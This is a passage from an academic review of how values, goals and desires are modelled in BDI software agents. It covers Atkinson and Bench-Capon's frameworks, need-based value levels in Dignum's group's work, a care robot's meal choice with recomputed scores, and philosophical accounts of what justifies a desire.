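Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *States, goals and values* (2016) put explicit goals back into the model. In the 2007 version, a goal was only a fixed combination of basic propositions, so an agent could satisfy it in just one way, and nobody could dispute whether a given state satisfied it. The designer also marked moves with a + to show that they promoted a value such as security, with no explanation of why they did.

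The revision replaces these markings with two sets of rules. The set Θ defines complex terms from basic propositions, and the set Δ, which takes the place of δ, links those terms to values. Nina's case might look like this:

- In Θ: homeSecure ← strongLock and not brokenWindow
- In Δ: affects(security, current, next, +) if homeSecure is false in the current state and true in the next

A new lock no longer counts as promoting security while the back window is broken, a condition that the fixed number in the 2005 triple could not express. Nina's neighbour can now also object to her definition of a secure home, or to the rule that connects it with security.

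A goal now concerns two states, the current one and the one the agent is aiming for. That gives four types.

| Type of goal | Now | Afterwards | Example for Nina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | False | True | The door is hard to force |
| Remedy | True | False | The window is broken |
| Maintenance | True | True | The back door is locked |
| Avoidance | False | False | A stranger has a key |

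These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Nina could make her lock green, but that doesn't mean a green lock is one of her goals. A state becomes a goal when a rule in Δ connects the change with a value.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon derive an agent's goals from its values instead of giving it a list of goals, because goals come and go. An agent may want to visit New Orleans without wanting to live there, so someone would have to take the visit off the list once the agent had been there long enough, and put it back when the desire returned. Values last longer. A customer who walks into a bar on a hot day wants to be happier, as he nearly always does. He is thirsty, so his goal is to quench his thirst, and a pint of lager is one way to do it. If he were lost in a desert, quenching his thirst would serve survival, and water would be a better choice.

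The agent's reasoning then follows the BDI cycle fairly closely. Its beliefs are the state it thinks it is in and whatever follows from Θ. It uses τ to find the state each available action would lead to, and Δ to check whether the change would achieve a goal that promotes a value. The actions that pass become candidate intentions. The agent raises the critical questions against them and filters them by its value order, as the 2005 agent did.

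An agent can gain a new desire while its values stay the same, as when a worker comes to want overtime. Suppose she works eight hours at a rate of 10, earning 80, and cares about money only up to 75. She doesn't want overtime because it would reduce her leisure without promoting money. If her employer cuts the rate to 9, she earns 72 and has a reason to want the extra hours, provided they leave her enough free time. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that an employer could attract more people to overtime by paying them less.

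Even with the revision, Nina can desire a town without burglary only if her model contains a joint action that leads to one. The rules can link such a town to security whether or not she has a plan for bringing it about, but the paper defines a desire as wanting to reach a state by a particular transition. The joint action may be one in which the police do the work and she does nothing.

### Disagreeing about what promotes a value

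Because each agent can have its own version of Δ, two agents with the same values can want different things. In the paper's example, Mary and Jane are each offered a job in Australia that would make them rich and famous but separate them from a partner in Britain. Both value money, relationships and happiness. For Jane, success promotes happiness, so she moves. For Mary, separation demotes happiness, so she stays if she ranks it above money.

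Mary and Jane may rank their values identically. A value order could not then explain why they choose differently, but their rules do. Mary can challenge Jane's rule by asking whether Jane will really be happy so far from her partner, and Jane can challenge Mary's by asking whether Mary will come to regret the career she gave up. If each persuades the other, moving to Australia both promotes and demotes happiness, and they need a priority between the two rules. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest basing it on loss aversion, the tendency to care more about avoiding losses than about making gains. A loss-averse agent would put maintenance and avoidance goals first, and would stay.

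Agents could also disagree about whether they have achieved a goal. Nina's neighbour might say that no home is secure without an alarm. Representing this would require a separate version of Θ for each agent, which the paper allows but does not develop.

### When a value is at stake

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's agent looks for any change that would promote a value, but the agent that Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo describe in *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation* (2013) forms a moral goal when something violates a value. They were designing virtual companions and characters for interactive stories, which need believable feelings about what they do.

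In their architecture, a value consists of its importance r, the degree d to which society shares it, and a set of violation conditions. Both numbers run from −1 to 1. Max, their main character, values honesty. The agent goes through these steps:

1. It perceives its surroundings and updates its beliefs.
2. It checks the violation conditions of its values. When Max sees a robber take an old lady's necklace, a violation condition for honesty holds, and honesty is at stake.
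3. It forms goals. Max can adopt the moral goal of re-establishing honesty. He can also adopt individual goals, such as eating an ice cream, when their own conditions hold.
4. It works out its plans in part and predicts the emotions that each would bring.
5. It commits to the plan with the best emotional balance and begins to carry it out.
6. It observes the results and reacts to them. If Max stops the robber, he feels proud and the old lady feels grateful.

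Four emotions enter the choice at step 4. The agent expects joy from achieving individual goals, distress from making others unachievable, pride from restoring values and self-reproach from putting values at stake. Combining the paper's equations gives the score of a plan π:

u(π) = (P / E) × (joy + pride − distress − self-reproach)

P is the plan's probability of success and E is its cost. Joy and distress are calculated by summing the importance of the goals concerned, and pride and self-reproach by summing r + d for the values concerned.

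Suppose Max wants Mary's chocolate candy, with importance 0.8. Stealing it has a 0.9 chance of success and asking for it has a 0.5 chance, and each has a cost of 1. If r + d for honesty is 1.4, stealing scores 0.9 × (0.8 − 1.4) = −0.54 and asking scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so he asks. If r + d is 0.2, stealing scores 0.54 and he steals. Honesty was not at stake beforehand, and his desire for the candy did not come from a value. Honesty only affects how he pursues the candy, whereas in the robber example a value was the source of the goal.

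The emotions put goals and values on one scale so that the agent can trade them off, but a programmer could rename all four as plain gains and losses without changing which plan the agent chooses. The emotions matter more at step 6, where the agent needs something to express. If stealing the candy took twice the effort, the formula would halve Max's self-reproach and raise his score for stealing from −0.54 to −0.27, even though the theft would be just as dishonest. Battaglino and colleagues had not yet implemented the model or compared its predictions with human behaviour.

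They do give motives a role, which the Liverpool critical questions do not. In their account, an action is praiseworthy only if a goal that depends on a value motivated it, so the minister who taxes sugar to help her husband's company would deserve no praise. But their rule for pride is looser and requires only that the agent's own action removed the violation. Someone could meet it by stopping a robber in order to keep the necklace.

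### From abstract goals to practical ones

The four goal types in the 2016 paper differ in how a proposition changes. Zurek and Mokkas, whose work Morgan and Wyner summarise, classify goals by how close they are to action. An abstract goal is to promote values to some extent. An unreachable goal is an abstract goal of promoting values as much as possible. A material goal is a situation that satisfies an abstract goal, and a practical goal is a material goal that the agent can achieve.

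Distinguishing these kinds of goals helps with the earlier problem that Nina couldn't want a town without burglary. Her abstract goal is to be reasonably secure, while being as secure as possible would be an unreachable one. A town without burglary is a material goal, and a deadbolt is a practical one. She can therefore have such a town as a goal even though she has no way to bring it about.

Most authors are less careful about goals than this. For their systematic review, Morgan and Wyner searched three databases and two workshops on values and ethics in AI and found 399 results. They screened titles and abstracts and kept 57 articles. For each article, they filled in a form recording, among other things, how it linked values to goals.

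Morgan and Wyner found more agreement about values than about goals. Authors who defined values explicitly generally agreed that they are abstract principles that guide behaviour. Authors defined goals less often, usually as states of affairs that the agent wants to bring about. They usually linked values to goals through promotion, where the agent picks the action at each step that best promotes its values and may reach a goal along the way. Morgan and Wyner often could not tell whether an agent was pursuing a goal or simply ended up in a good state. They list the connection between values and goals among the field's open problems, and recommend explicit goals because an agent can reason flexibly about how to reach them.

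The sample is somewhat narrow. Twenty of the 57 articles came from the two workshops, and the database search required the phrase "value-based reasoning" or "value-based argumentation", neither of which appears in Battaglino and colleagues' article. The review is therefore better evidence about the tradition that grew out of the Liverpool work than about all designs that derive goals from values.

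### Can a value justify the desire it produces?

The 2014 workshop version of *States, Goals and Values* says that its agents "replace" desires with values. The 2016 version says that they "justify" desires with values, though the mechanism is the same. If someone asks Nina why she wants a lock, she can answer that it promotes security. But the rule she is citing is the one that gave her the desire, so she may seem to be offering the desire as its own justification.

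A value can both produce a desire and justify it without circularity if the value is distinct from the desire. Similarly, seeing rain both makes someone believe that it is raining and justifies the belief, because there are grounds for trusting eyesight that don't depend on that particular belief.

Some of the farmer's values fail this condition. He takes the seeds across to make progress, but progress just means moving his possessions across. He guards the chicken because he values having it. These justifications are circular, because the designer started with what the farmer should want and then wrote a value to match. Friendship meets the condition, because it explains why he wants to travel with the dog and could also explain why he visits a sick neighbour. Nina's value of security meets it too, because it gives her a reason to mend the window as well as to buy a lock.

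Even a value that passes justifies less than it did in the 2005 design, where Nina could have a desire that no value supported. If values produce all of an agent's desires, every desire has a supporting value. Galahad's belief in national purity would then give him both a desire to destroy Paraguayans and a reason for it. His critics could still object to his plan, but they could not show that his desire lacks a supporting value, so having one does little to justify it.

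They could also ask why purity should matter. Atkinson and Bench-Capon agree that "I want it because I want it" is no explanation, but add that "Something must be taken as given", and they prefer to begin with values. They cite Aristotle, who thought that people choose honour, pleasure and understanding for their own sake. Atkinson and Bench-Capon leave aside the further machinery needed to justify the values themselves. The chain of reasons therefore stops at a value without circling back to the desire. This still improves on an unexplained list of desires, because a few lasting values account for many desires and help people see where they disagree.

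In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider a stronger check. They ask whether an action could promote a value and yet give the agent no reason to perform it, perhaps because the action is morally or legally unacceptable. An agent can rank money above morality if morality is just another value, but no ordering of values can restore an argument that a moral objection has cancelled. Atkinson and Bench-Capon are unsure whether agents should ever reason this way. Such reasoning would stop Galahad, but only because a moral rule from outside his own values had ruled out the plan.

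## Values as needs that an agent keeps satisfied

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's agents rank their values, and the ranking stays the same no matter how well they have already served each value. If Nina ranks security above pleasure, she will choose another lock over an evening out whenever the lock would still promote security, even if she has spent the last six weekends fitting locks. Most people would want the evening out by then. Frank Dignum, a computer scientist then at Utrecht University, worked with several co-authors on agents whose priorities change in this way. In their most developed designs, a value works like the need for food. Its level of satisfaction falls when the agent neglects it and rises when the agent attends to it, and the agent tries to keep that level from getting too low.

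### Drives in a pub

At first the levels belonged to drives rather than values. Gennaro Di Tosto and Frank Dignum described agents with both drives and values in Giardini and Amblard's collection *Multi-Agent-Based Simulation XIII* (2013). They wanted to know why Italians complied at once with a ban on smoking in bars and restaurants, while many people in the Netherlands kept violating theirs. Italian legislators had presented the ban as a matter of public health and Dutch legislators as one of working conditions. Di Tosto and Dignum suspected that this difference in values affected how readily people accepted the law.

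A drive is an internal need, such as the need for nicotine or for company. Its level is

D = tanh(β(α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ − k))

Each x is a feature of the agent's behaviour or surroundings that affects the drive, and α is how strongly it does so. The constant k is the amount the drive uses up in each time step, β sets the speed and direction of change, and the tanh function keeps the level between −1 and 1. When the level falls below a threshold, the agent has a need. For nicotine, α is 1.5 and k is 0.8, so a step contributes 0.7 with a cigarette and −0.8 without one. The printed formula has no term for the previous level, but these contributions presumably add up over time, since β is meant to set the speed of change.

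In this design, values, which have no levels, settle conflicts between drives. For example, an agent may need both the company it can find at the pub and the comfort it can find at home. It goes to the pub if it ranks equality above individualism, and otherwise stays at home. The same ranking determines whether a non-smoker who needs company will complain about the smoke and risk spoiling the evening.

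Di Tosto and Dignum ran the simulation with 60 agents. When the agents ranked equality higher, they socialized enough to satisfy their need for company, but the non-smokers never got enough relief from the smoke. When the agents ranked individualism higher, the non-smokers were better off and the smokers had less company. The ranking of values therefore changed who benefited, although the agents had the same conflicting drives in both runs. The simulation doesn't explain the difference between Italy and the Netherlands, because its agents react to each other's smoke and complaints but have no law to obey.

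### Targets, states and shortfalls

In *No Pizza for You* (2017), Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues attached the level to values instead of drives. Their example is a robot that looks after an elderly person and has to serve meals that fit that person's values. Programmers often decide in advance how an agent will choose between plans, either by the order of the plans in a file or by a criterion such as speed. That can work for an agent with one kind of task, but a care robot makes many unrelated decisions, and its programmer would have to anticipate all of them.

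The robot stores three numbers for each value v:

- The target T(v) is the level the value should reach. It stays constant throughout the agent's life.
- The state S(v) is how well satisfied the value is now, on the same scale. It decays over time if the agent does nothing for the value.
- The salience sal(v, g) is how much the value matters to the goal g that the agent is working on.

The current importance of the value is its salience multiplied by a function of the shortfall:

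CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v)), where f(x) = (max{x, 0})²

A value at or above its target has no importance. Below the target, squaring the shortfall makes large shortfalls count for much more than small ones. With a target of 100, raising a value from 50 to 60 reduces the squared shortfall by 900, while raising it from 80 to 90 reduces it by 300.

Nina's choice would then change from one weekend to the next, even with the same targets and saliences. Suppose that her targets for security and pleasure are both 100, their saliences are equal, and her current levels are 40 for security and 60 for pleasure. A new lock would add 30 to security, and a concert would add 30 to pleasure. Her squared shortfalls would total 30² + 40² = 2,500 with the lock and 60² + 10² = 3,700 with the concert, so she fits the lock. By the next weekend both levels have decayed by 10, leaving security at 60 and pleasure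 at 50. The total would now be 10² + 50² = 2,600 with a second lock and 40² + 20² = 2,000 with the concert, so she goes to the concert.

The decay in this example makes more sense for pleasure than for security. People miss concerts after a while, but a lock is as strong a week later as on the day Nina fitted it. If her level of security falls anyway, she will eventually buy a lock she doesn't need. Decay would suit security better if the level measured how safe she feels. Cranefield and colleagues leave the pattern of decay open but use the same function for every concrete value.

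They also require that values that conflict on Schwartz's circle never be important at the same time. This is hard to guarantee in their model, because both values will fall below their targets if an agent neglects them for long enough. The designer can keep one of them unimportant only by giving it a low salience. A person can be short of money and also feel that he does too little for others, and his robot would be most useful if it could take both into account.

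### Goal-plan trees

Choosing a meal involves several decisions that depend on each other. Visser, Dignum and colleagues (2016) describe a BDI agent's execution as a sequence of choice points where the agent picks its next plan. A goal-plan tree sets out these choice points in advance. The agent can achieve a goal through any one of the plans below it in the tree, but to complete a plan it must achieve all of that plan's subgoals.

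The robot's top goal is that the user eats. The only plan for this goal has three subgoals: choosing a meal, preparing it and having the user eat it. The options are toast, a frozen meal, pizza from a local firm within walking distance, and pizza from a multinational that Cranefield and colleagues call "evil". The multinational's pizza is cheaper but less sustainable. The designer attaches numbers to the plans for how much they would change each value. The total changes for each meal are as follows.

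| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Evil pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |

"Desire" is the name of a value here, and it measures how far the user gets the meal he wants. The figures for local pizza are averages, because the user can walk to the shop only in good weather, which has a probability of 50%, and otherwise drives. Eating pizza lowers health by 5 and walking raises it by 4, so health changes by −3 on average. Sustainability rises by 10 for walking and 7 for driving, an average of 8.5.

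A program converts the tree into constraints, which are conditions that any solution must satisfy:

1. Every goal and plan has a variable made up of four numbers, one for each value it could change.
2. The numbers for a plan are the sums of those for its subgoals. If the designer has attached effects to the plan itself, the program uses those instead.
3. Every goal has a row of switches, one for each plan that could achieve it, and exactly one switch must be on. The goal takes its numbers from the plan that is switched on, and that plan's preconditions must hold.
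4. Shared variables connect the branches. If the robot chooses pizza, the variable for food is set to pizza, and the robot cannot go on to defrost a frozen meal.
5. Where a plan begins by finding out something uncertain, such as the weather, the program makes a copy of the branch for each possible answer and averages the results by probability.

A standard solver then looks for the switch settings that minimise the total importance of the values:

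Σ sal(v, g) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

In this sum S(v) has to mean the state after the plan, because the present state is the same whichever plan the robot chooses.

The robot ignores risk because the solver averages the outcomes before squaring the shortfall. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to raise or lower the user's health by 40. Its average effect is zero, so if his health is at 50, the solver gives it the same squared shortfall as no treatment, 2,500. But the squared shortfalls of the two outcomes are 100 and 8,100, which average 4,100, so a robot that squared first would avoid the treatment.

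The method doesn't change the BDI cycle. In Jason, a programming language for BDI agents, the programmer marks the goals for which values should guide the choice of plan. When the agent reaches such a goal, it calls the solver and then carries out the recommended plans in the usual way. It calls the solver again once it has checked the weather. If a recommended plan fails, the agent can recover by using plans that the solver didn't choose.

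The meal problem had 194 variables and 370 constraints, and the solver took an average of 0.23 seconds over ten runs on an ordinary computer. This is fast enough for choosing a meal, but the problem has only four meals, which a person could compare by hand. Ten independent choices with three plans each would have 59,049 combinations. Cranefield and colleagues left testing the method's performance on larger problems to future work.

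### Recomputing the meal

In the main test, all four values have the same salience and a target of 100. They start at 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose local pizza, but the printed numbers lead to a different choice. The table gives the squared shortfalls after each meal, with a salience of 1. Desire contributes nothing because it starts above its target and every meal raises it.

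| Option | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | 1,600 | 729 | 4,225 | 6,554 |
| Toast | 3,600 | 441 | 3,600 | 7,641 |
| No meal | 2,500 | 400 | 6,400 | 9,300 |
| Local pizza | 2,809 | 1,600 | 5,112.25 | 9,521.25 |
| Evil pizza | 3,025 | 900 | 7,225 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal has the lowest total, and local pizza does worse than serving nothing. Changing the saliences would not make local pizza the best option, because the frozen meal leaves the user better off on all three values that are below target. His health ends at 60 instead of 47, his wealth at 73 instead of 60, and his sustainability at 35 instead of 28.5. For the same reason, local pizza would not be best under any other function that rises with the shortfall and ignores surpluses.

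Some of the paper's numbers may be in the wrong place. If the targets and states are swapped, both pizzas and the frozen meal tie at zero, so the solver could have returned local pizza, but only by chance. Only one of the 24 ways to assign the four printed states to the four values makes local pizza the best meal: desire 20, health 80, wealth 110 and sustainability 50. Local pizza then scores about 5,951 and the frozen meal 6,225. This assignment is the printed list read in the order wealth, sustainability, health, desire. It also fits the choice of meal, since the user badly wants pizza and has money to spare. A mistake in the order is a plausible explanation, but nothing else in the paper confirms it.

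Cranefield and colleagues report three more choices. The robot serves the frozen meal when all four values are equally important. The printed effects support this choice, since with every state at 50 and equal saliences, the frozen meal scores 7,674 and toast, the next best, scores 9,126. The robot serves toast, the cheapest meal, when wealth matters far more than anything else.

The third choice is harder to explain. According to the paper, evil pizza is best when wealth is somewhat more important than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter at all, because evil pizza saves money. That is a reason to prefer evil pizza, which costs 10, to local pizza, which costs 20. But the frozen meal costs 7, so caring more about wealth is a reason to prefer it to evil pizza. Evil pizza can be the best choice only if the user's desire for it outweighs the harm to his health by enough.

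### From choosing plans to choosing what to do

The robot's values determine how it feeds the user, but someone else gave it the goal of feeding him. In *Simulations with Values* (2018), Heidari, Jensen and Dignum used levels to decide what an agent does in the first place. Their agents live in a simulated fishing village, where they choose jobs, organise or attend events, and decide whether to donate to the council.

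Each of Schwartz's ten values is modeled as a tank of water that loses 5 units per time step. The value's importance τ, from 0 to 100, is the level the villager wants the tank to reach. If the current level is λ, the priority of refilling the tank is 100 × (τ − λ)/τ, the percentage by which the level falls short of τ. The villager picks out the actions that promote the value with the highest priority, and can then choose among them using other considerations, such as norms and goals.

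An action adds (100 − τ) × σ to the tank, where τ is the value's importance and σ is larger for more significant actions. Taking a job has a σ of 1, so it adds 80 units for a value with an importance of 20, but only 20 units for a value with an importance of 80. A villager who cares a lot about power therefore has to do more to satisfy it. The formula breaks down when τ is 100, because every action then adds zero, so the tank eventually empties and no action can refill it.

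Heidari and colleagues compared two simulated villages, one that put power first and one that put universalism first. They had decided beforehand that fishing and donating serve universalism and that commercial events serve power. In the universalist village, people donated to the council and filled nearly all the places for fishers and captains. The power village had fewer fishers and held as many commercial events as the simulation allowed. These results show that the mechanism turns a difference in values into a difference in behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about real villages.

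The villagers' values are also motivating reasons in a way that the robot's are not. Being a captain can satisfy either power or universalism, but a villager who takes the job for the sake of universalism fills only the universalism tank. Two captains who do the same work for different motives can therefore end up with different needs. The robot, by contrast, counts all the effects of a meal, whatever the reason for choosing it.

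Heidari and colleagues think that values play an explicit part mainly in large decisions, such as moving house or changing jobs, and that norms and goals govern everyday behaviour. Schwartz thinks much the same. On this view, choosing dinner is an odd test of a value-based agent. Cranefield and colleagues partly agree. They claim that people often choose their norms and goals by their values, not that every decision is explicitly based on a value.

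### Urgency and justification

With levels, Nina can choose a deadbolt over a door chain because the deadbolt reduces her shortfall in security by more. The Liverpool framework gave her no basis for that choice. Levels also let an agent apply one criterion to largely unrelated decisions. In Cranefield and colleagues' example, someone who is trying to lose weight can still eat cake on his birthday, but he should walk to the shop to buy it if the shop is near enough. Health counts in both decisions, so neither needs its own rule.

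The drawback is that the designer has to supply many figures by hand, all on the same scale, and small errors in them can change which option scores highest. In the meal example as printed, toast raises sustainability by 20. If the designer had written 30, toast would have scored 6,541 and narrowly beaten the frozen meal. The model provides no way to check which figure is right, or whether ten points of sustainability matter as much to the user as ten points of health.

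Even with the right figures, a shortfall explains why a desire is urgent better than it shows that the desire is justified. Nina's security is 60 points below its target, which explains why she wants a lock now and why she wants it more than a concert, but not why her target is 100 or why security should have a target at all. The targets are inputs, as the payoffs were for Rao and Georgeff's politician. A low level of nicotine also explains why a smoker wants a cigarette, but few people would think it shows that he ought to have one.

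Di Tosto and Dignum could at least separate these two matters, because their design treated a craving as a drive and not a value. The 2017 model includes desire in its list of values, so the user's appetite for pizza goes into the same sum as his health. This is reasonable for a care robot, because the user's desire for pizza is a reason for the robot to serve it, whether or not he has a good reason to want it. But using the value of desire to justify the user's own desire would be circular, as with the farmer's value of progress.

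Treating a value as a need also implies that an agent can have enough of it. Suppose that Max, who was tempted to steal Mary's candy, has a target of 100 for honesty, that his recent honesty has raised his level to 120, and that stealing would lower it to 105. His level would still be above the target, so the theft would add nothing to the sum, and the slightest shortfall in pleasure would be enough to make him steal. Hunger works like this, because someone who has eaten plenty has little reason to eat more. But Max's recent honesty gives him no less reason to leave the candy alone, because it still belongs to Mary.

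## Whether values add anything to preferences, desires and norms

The care robot chose meals by comparing four numbers, and it would have chosen the same meals if its designer had called those numbers preferences. A sceptic could say the same about most of the designs so far. Nina buys a lock because it scores well on some measure, and calling that measure "security" may help people read the program but doesn't change what it does. Several researchers have built agents that choose sensibly among their plans without storing any values.

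### Choosing without values

Visser, Thangarajah and Harland (2011), in *Reasoning About Preferences in BDI Agent Systems*, gave an agent preferences about its plans. Their example is an agent that books holidays. A holiday has properties, such as the type of transport, and each plan for booking one determines some of them. The user might score planes 0 and trains 100, where 0 is best. The agent then scores its plans against all the user's preferences, sorts them from best to worst, and tries them in order until one succeeds.

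Preferences also affect the order of subgoals. If the user prefers to fly with Jetstar when the accommodation is a hotel, the agent books the accommodation first so that it knows whether the preference applies. A preference differs from a goal because the agent can succeed without satisfying it. A user who made flying with "Dodgy Airlines" a goal would refuse to travel any other way.

Nunes and Luck (2014), in *Softgoal-based Plan Selection in Model-driven BDI Agents*, thought that preferences about such specific features might be hard to reuse. Their agent has softgoals instead. A softgoal is a broad objective that no plan ever achieves but that plans satisfy to different degrees. Each plan has an expected contribution to each softgoal, from 0 to 1, which is an average of its possible contributions weighted by their probabilities. The agent's preferences are weights on the softgoals that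 add up to 1, and it picks the plan with the highest utility:

PU(p) = Σ Pref(sg) × EC(p, sg)

Here EC(p, sg) is the expected contribution of plan p to softgoal sg. In their test, an agent has to get to work. Safety means not crashing, and security means not being robbed. Their figures give these expected contributions.

| Plan | Safety | Security | Speed | Low cost | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
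| Bicycle | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Bus | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Car | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Motorcycle | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

An agent that cares equally about speed and comfort, and nothing else, chooses to drive (scoring 0.69). One that cares equally about safety and low cost chooses to cycle (0.90). Nunes and Luck simulated 5,000 journeys with random preferences and random mishaps. Their method achieved an average satisfaction of 0.66, only slightly better than always driving (0.64), while choosing at random achieved 0.60. The test measured satisfaction by the same weighted sum that the method tries to maximise, so it could not show whether the weights capture what matters to a commuter.

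Softgoals don't help the sceptic much, because they are values under another name. Nunes and Luck say that softgoals are known as values in the literature on decision making, and one of their softgoals is security. The holiday agent is a better example for the sceptic, since its preferences concern only features of plans.

Norms can also guide an agent, but they are flexible constraints that it can violate, as Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues point out in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*. An agent therefore needs a way to resolve conflicts between norms and desires. The BOID architecture, which Broersen and colleagues published in 2002, adds obligations to beliefs, intentions and desires, and resolves conflicts among them by a fixed order that the designer chooses. Suppose Nina wants to drill a hole for a deadbolt, but her lease forbids drilling. A "social" agent puts obligations before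 desires and would not drill, while a "selfish" agent would.

*The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) derives an agent's desires, goals and intentions from a single list of preferences. For example, Alice would most like to visit John on Saturdays. If she can't, she would visit her parents, and if she can't do that either, she would watch a film at home.

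- All three outcomes are desires, because she finds each of them acceptable.
- Her goal is the outcome she prefers, which is to visit John.
- Her intention must also fit her beliefs. If she believes John is away, she intends to visit her parents.
- Her "social intention" must also comply with norms. If John is confined to his home and the law forbids visitors, she visits her parents even though he is in.

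A computer can work all this out in time proportional to the size of the problem. But the theory gives no reason why Alice would rather see John than her parents, because it contains only the rule that lists them in that order.

The sceptic can also argue more generally from a result that Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage reached independently, which the philosopher John Pollock recounts in *Evaluative Cognition*. If an agent's preferences, including its preferences among bets, satisfy certain axioms, a numerical utility function can represent them. So if an agent that reasons from values satisfies the axioms, another agent could make all the same choices by maximising a utility function that doesn't refer to values. The axioms require an agent to be able to compare any two options, so the result doesn't cover an agent whose partial value order leaves it unable to compare some of them.

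### Values in two recent accounts of BDI agents

Some descriptions of BDI agents don't treat values separately. In their survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) write that desires represent an agent's "goals, preferences, and values", though they mention this as background and don't argue for it. This grouping fits values poorly, because they describe desires as states of the world that the agent aims to achieve, and there is no state in which Nina has finished achieving security.

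Zuppiroli and colleagues' formal vocabulary requires every desire to have at least one belief that motivates it. A desire may also have a justification, but no rule in the vocabulary requires one, and none mentions values. In one of their examples, a student named Mark wants to finish his degree because he believes that computer science graduates have good job prospects and that he is good at science. Another student with the same beliefs might not want to finish his degree if he didn't care about getting a good job. Philosophers disagree about whether this record of Mark's reasons leaves something out, and if so, what.

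### Four views of what supports a desire

David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. On a Humean view, Mark's record lacks another desire, the desire for a good job. Nina's stored triple ⟨security, door hard to force, 0.7⟩ then records how one desire serves another, more general one. It gives her a reason to want the lock because she wants to be secure, but nothing further justifies wanting security. If Hume is right, listing values among desires does little harm.

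John Searle argued in *Rationality in Action* (2001) that people can have reasons that don't depend on their desires. Someone who orders a beer and drinks it has a reason to pay for it, even if he finds no desire to pay. Recognising this reason can then make him want to pay. A designer who agrees with Searle would want the agent to store commitments as well as values, and BOID's obligations are closer to commitments than Nina's triple is.

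Commitments may also work differently from values in deliberation. *Strength And Order In Practical Reasoning* (2002) describes someone whose wish to invest in Impressionist paintings is a reason to fly to Paris next weekend, but who has promised to spend that weekend at the beach with his family. The promise is what the philosopher Joseph Raz calls an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It stops the wish to invest from counting, so it doesn't have to outweigh that wish. Unusually low prices might still justify renegotiating or breaking the promise. An agent that only added up numbers could imitate this by giving promises a very large weight, but it would still be weighing the promise against the wish instead of excluding the wish.

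Raz also holds that people want things because they see something good in them, and that they normally stop wanting something when they learn there is nothing good about it. He thinks there are many kinds of good, including friendship, loyalty and justice, and sees no reason why one of them should dominate. This view suits Nina's triple best, since the triple presents a value as the reason for a desire. It also means that a triple can be wrong. Galahad's triple for national purity would not justify his desire to destroy Paraguayans, even if everyone he knew accepted purity as a value.

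T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), agreed that reasons don't rest on desires but denied that value provides them. On his account, to call something valuable is to say that it has other properties that give people reasons. If a resort is pleasant, that is a reason to go there, and its being good is not an additional reason. By the same argument, Nina's reason for wanting a new lock is that the old one is easy to force, and "security" is only a label for this kind of reason. On this view, Mark's record looks nearly complete, because it connects his desire to his beliefs about jobs and himself.

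One reply to Scanlon is that security is more like being pleasant than like being good, so it can be a reason in its own right. A designer doesn't need to settle this, because in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2016 version a rule defines a secure home as one with a strong lock and an unbroken window, so the agent could give either the value or the facts as its reason. The 2005 triple is harder to defend on Scanlon's view, because it keeps the value and leaves out most of the facts.

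### Pollock's likings

Pollock developed a position between Hume's and Raz's in enough detail to suggest a program. He uses "value" to mean whatever an agent measures when it compares goals and plans, so his values are numbers attached to situations rather than standards such as security.

Pollock begins with the problem of storing preferences. Because the worth of one thing can depend on another, a preference ranking has to include combinations. For 150 features that each have two possible states, he calculates that the ranking would have 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. His count includes impossible combinations in which a feature is in both states at once, but excluding them still leaves more than 10⁷¹ entries. Ramsey and Savage showed that a suitable preference ranking yields a utility function, but no agent could store such a ranking.

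Numbers take far less room because an agent can add them. By default, V(P & Q) = V(P) + V(Q), so the 150 features need only about 300 entries, plus some exceptions. If ice cream is worth 10 and a dill pickle is worth 2, the two together are worth 12 by default. Someone who finds ice cream disgusting after a pickle can store a separate entry of 3 for that combination, which overrides the sum. Rankings can't be added this way because they show that ice cream is better than a pickle but not by how much.

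A designer could write the entries in, but Pollock doubts that this would work for a sophisticated agent. An agent cannot value democracy without the concept of democracy, which requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. It therefore has to acquire such entries as it learns.

Pollock argues that desires can't be the source because people can criticise them. He imagines a woman who longs to travel abroad, but when she goes, the flights bore her and she hates the food. She hadn't considered the flights, and she had wrongly expected to like the food. It would be irrational for her to keep wanting to travel. Pollock finds the opposite fault in himself, since he knows he always enjoys skiing, but this doesn't make him want to go.

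Pollock's final test is situation-liking, a feeling of satisfaction with how things are now. Liking a kind of thing is not the source, since someone might say for years that they like foreign travel before noticing that they never enjoy it. Pollock corrects situation-liking for false beliefs, because a machine that convinced him he had discovered a unified theory of physics would make him happy without giving him what he wanted. An agent should therefore aim for the situation it would like best if it knew the relevant facts.

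On this account, the 0.7 in Nina's triple would be a prediction of how much better she would like her life with a door that is hard to force. She could fit the lock, see how she felt, and revise the number. This improves on the 2005 design, in which nothing else stored in the agent supported the number. But the prediction is only about what Nina would like, so her neighbour could accept it and still not care about the lock. And if Galahad would like a world without Paraguayans even when he knew all the facts, his desire would pass Pollock's test. Pollock wanted to explain how people evaluate things, and explicitly set aside the question of what is really valuable.

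### New situations and shared terms

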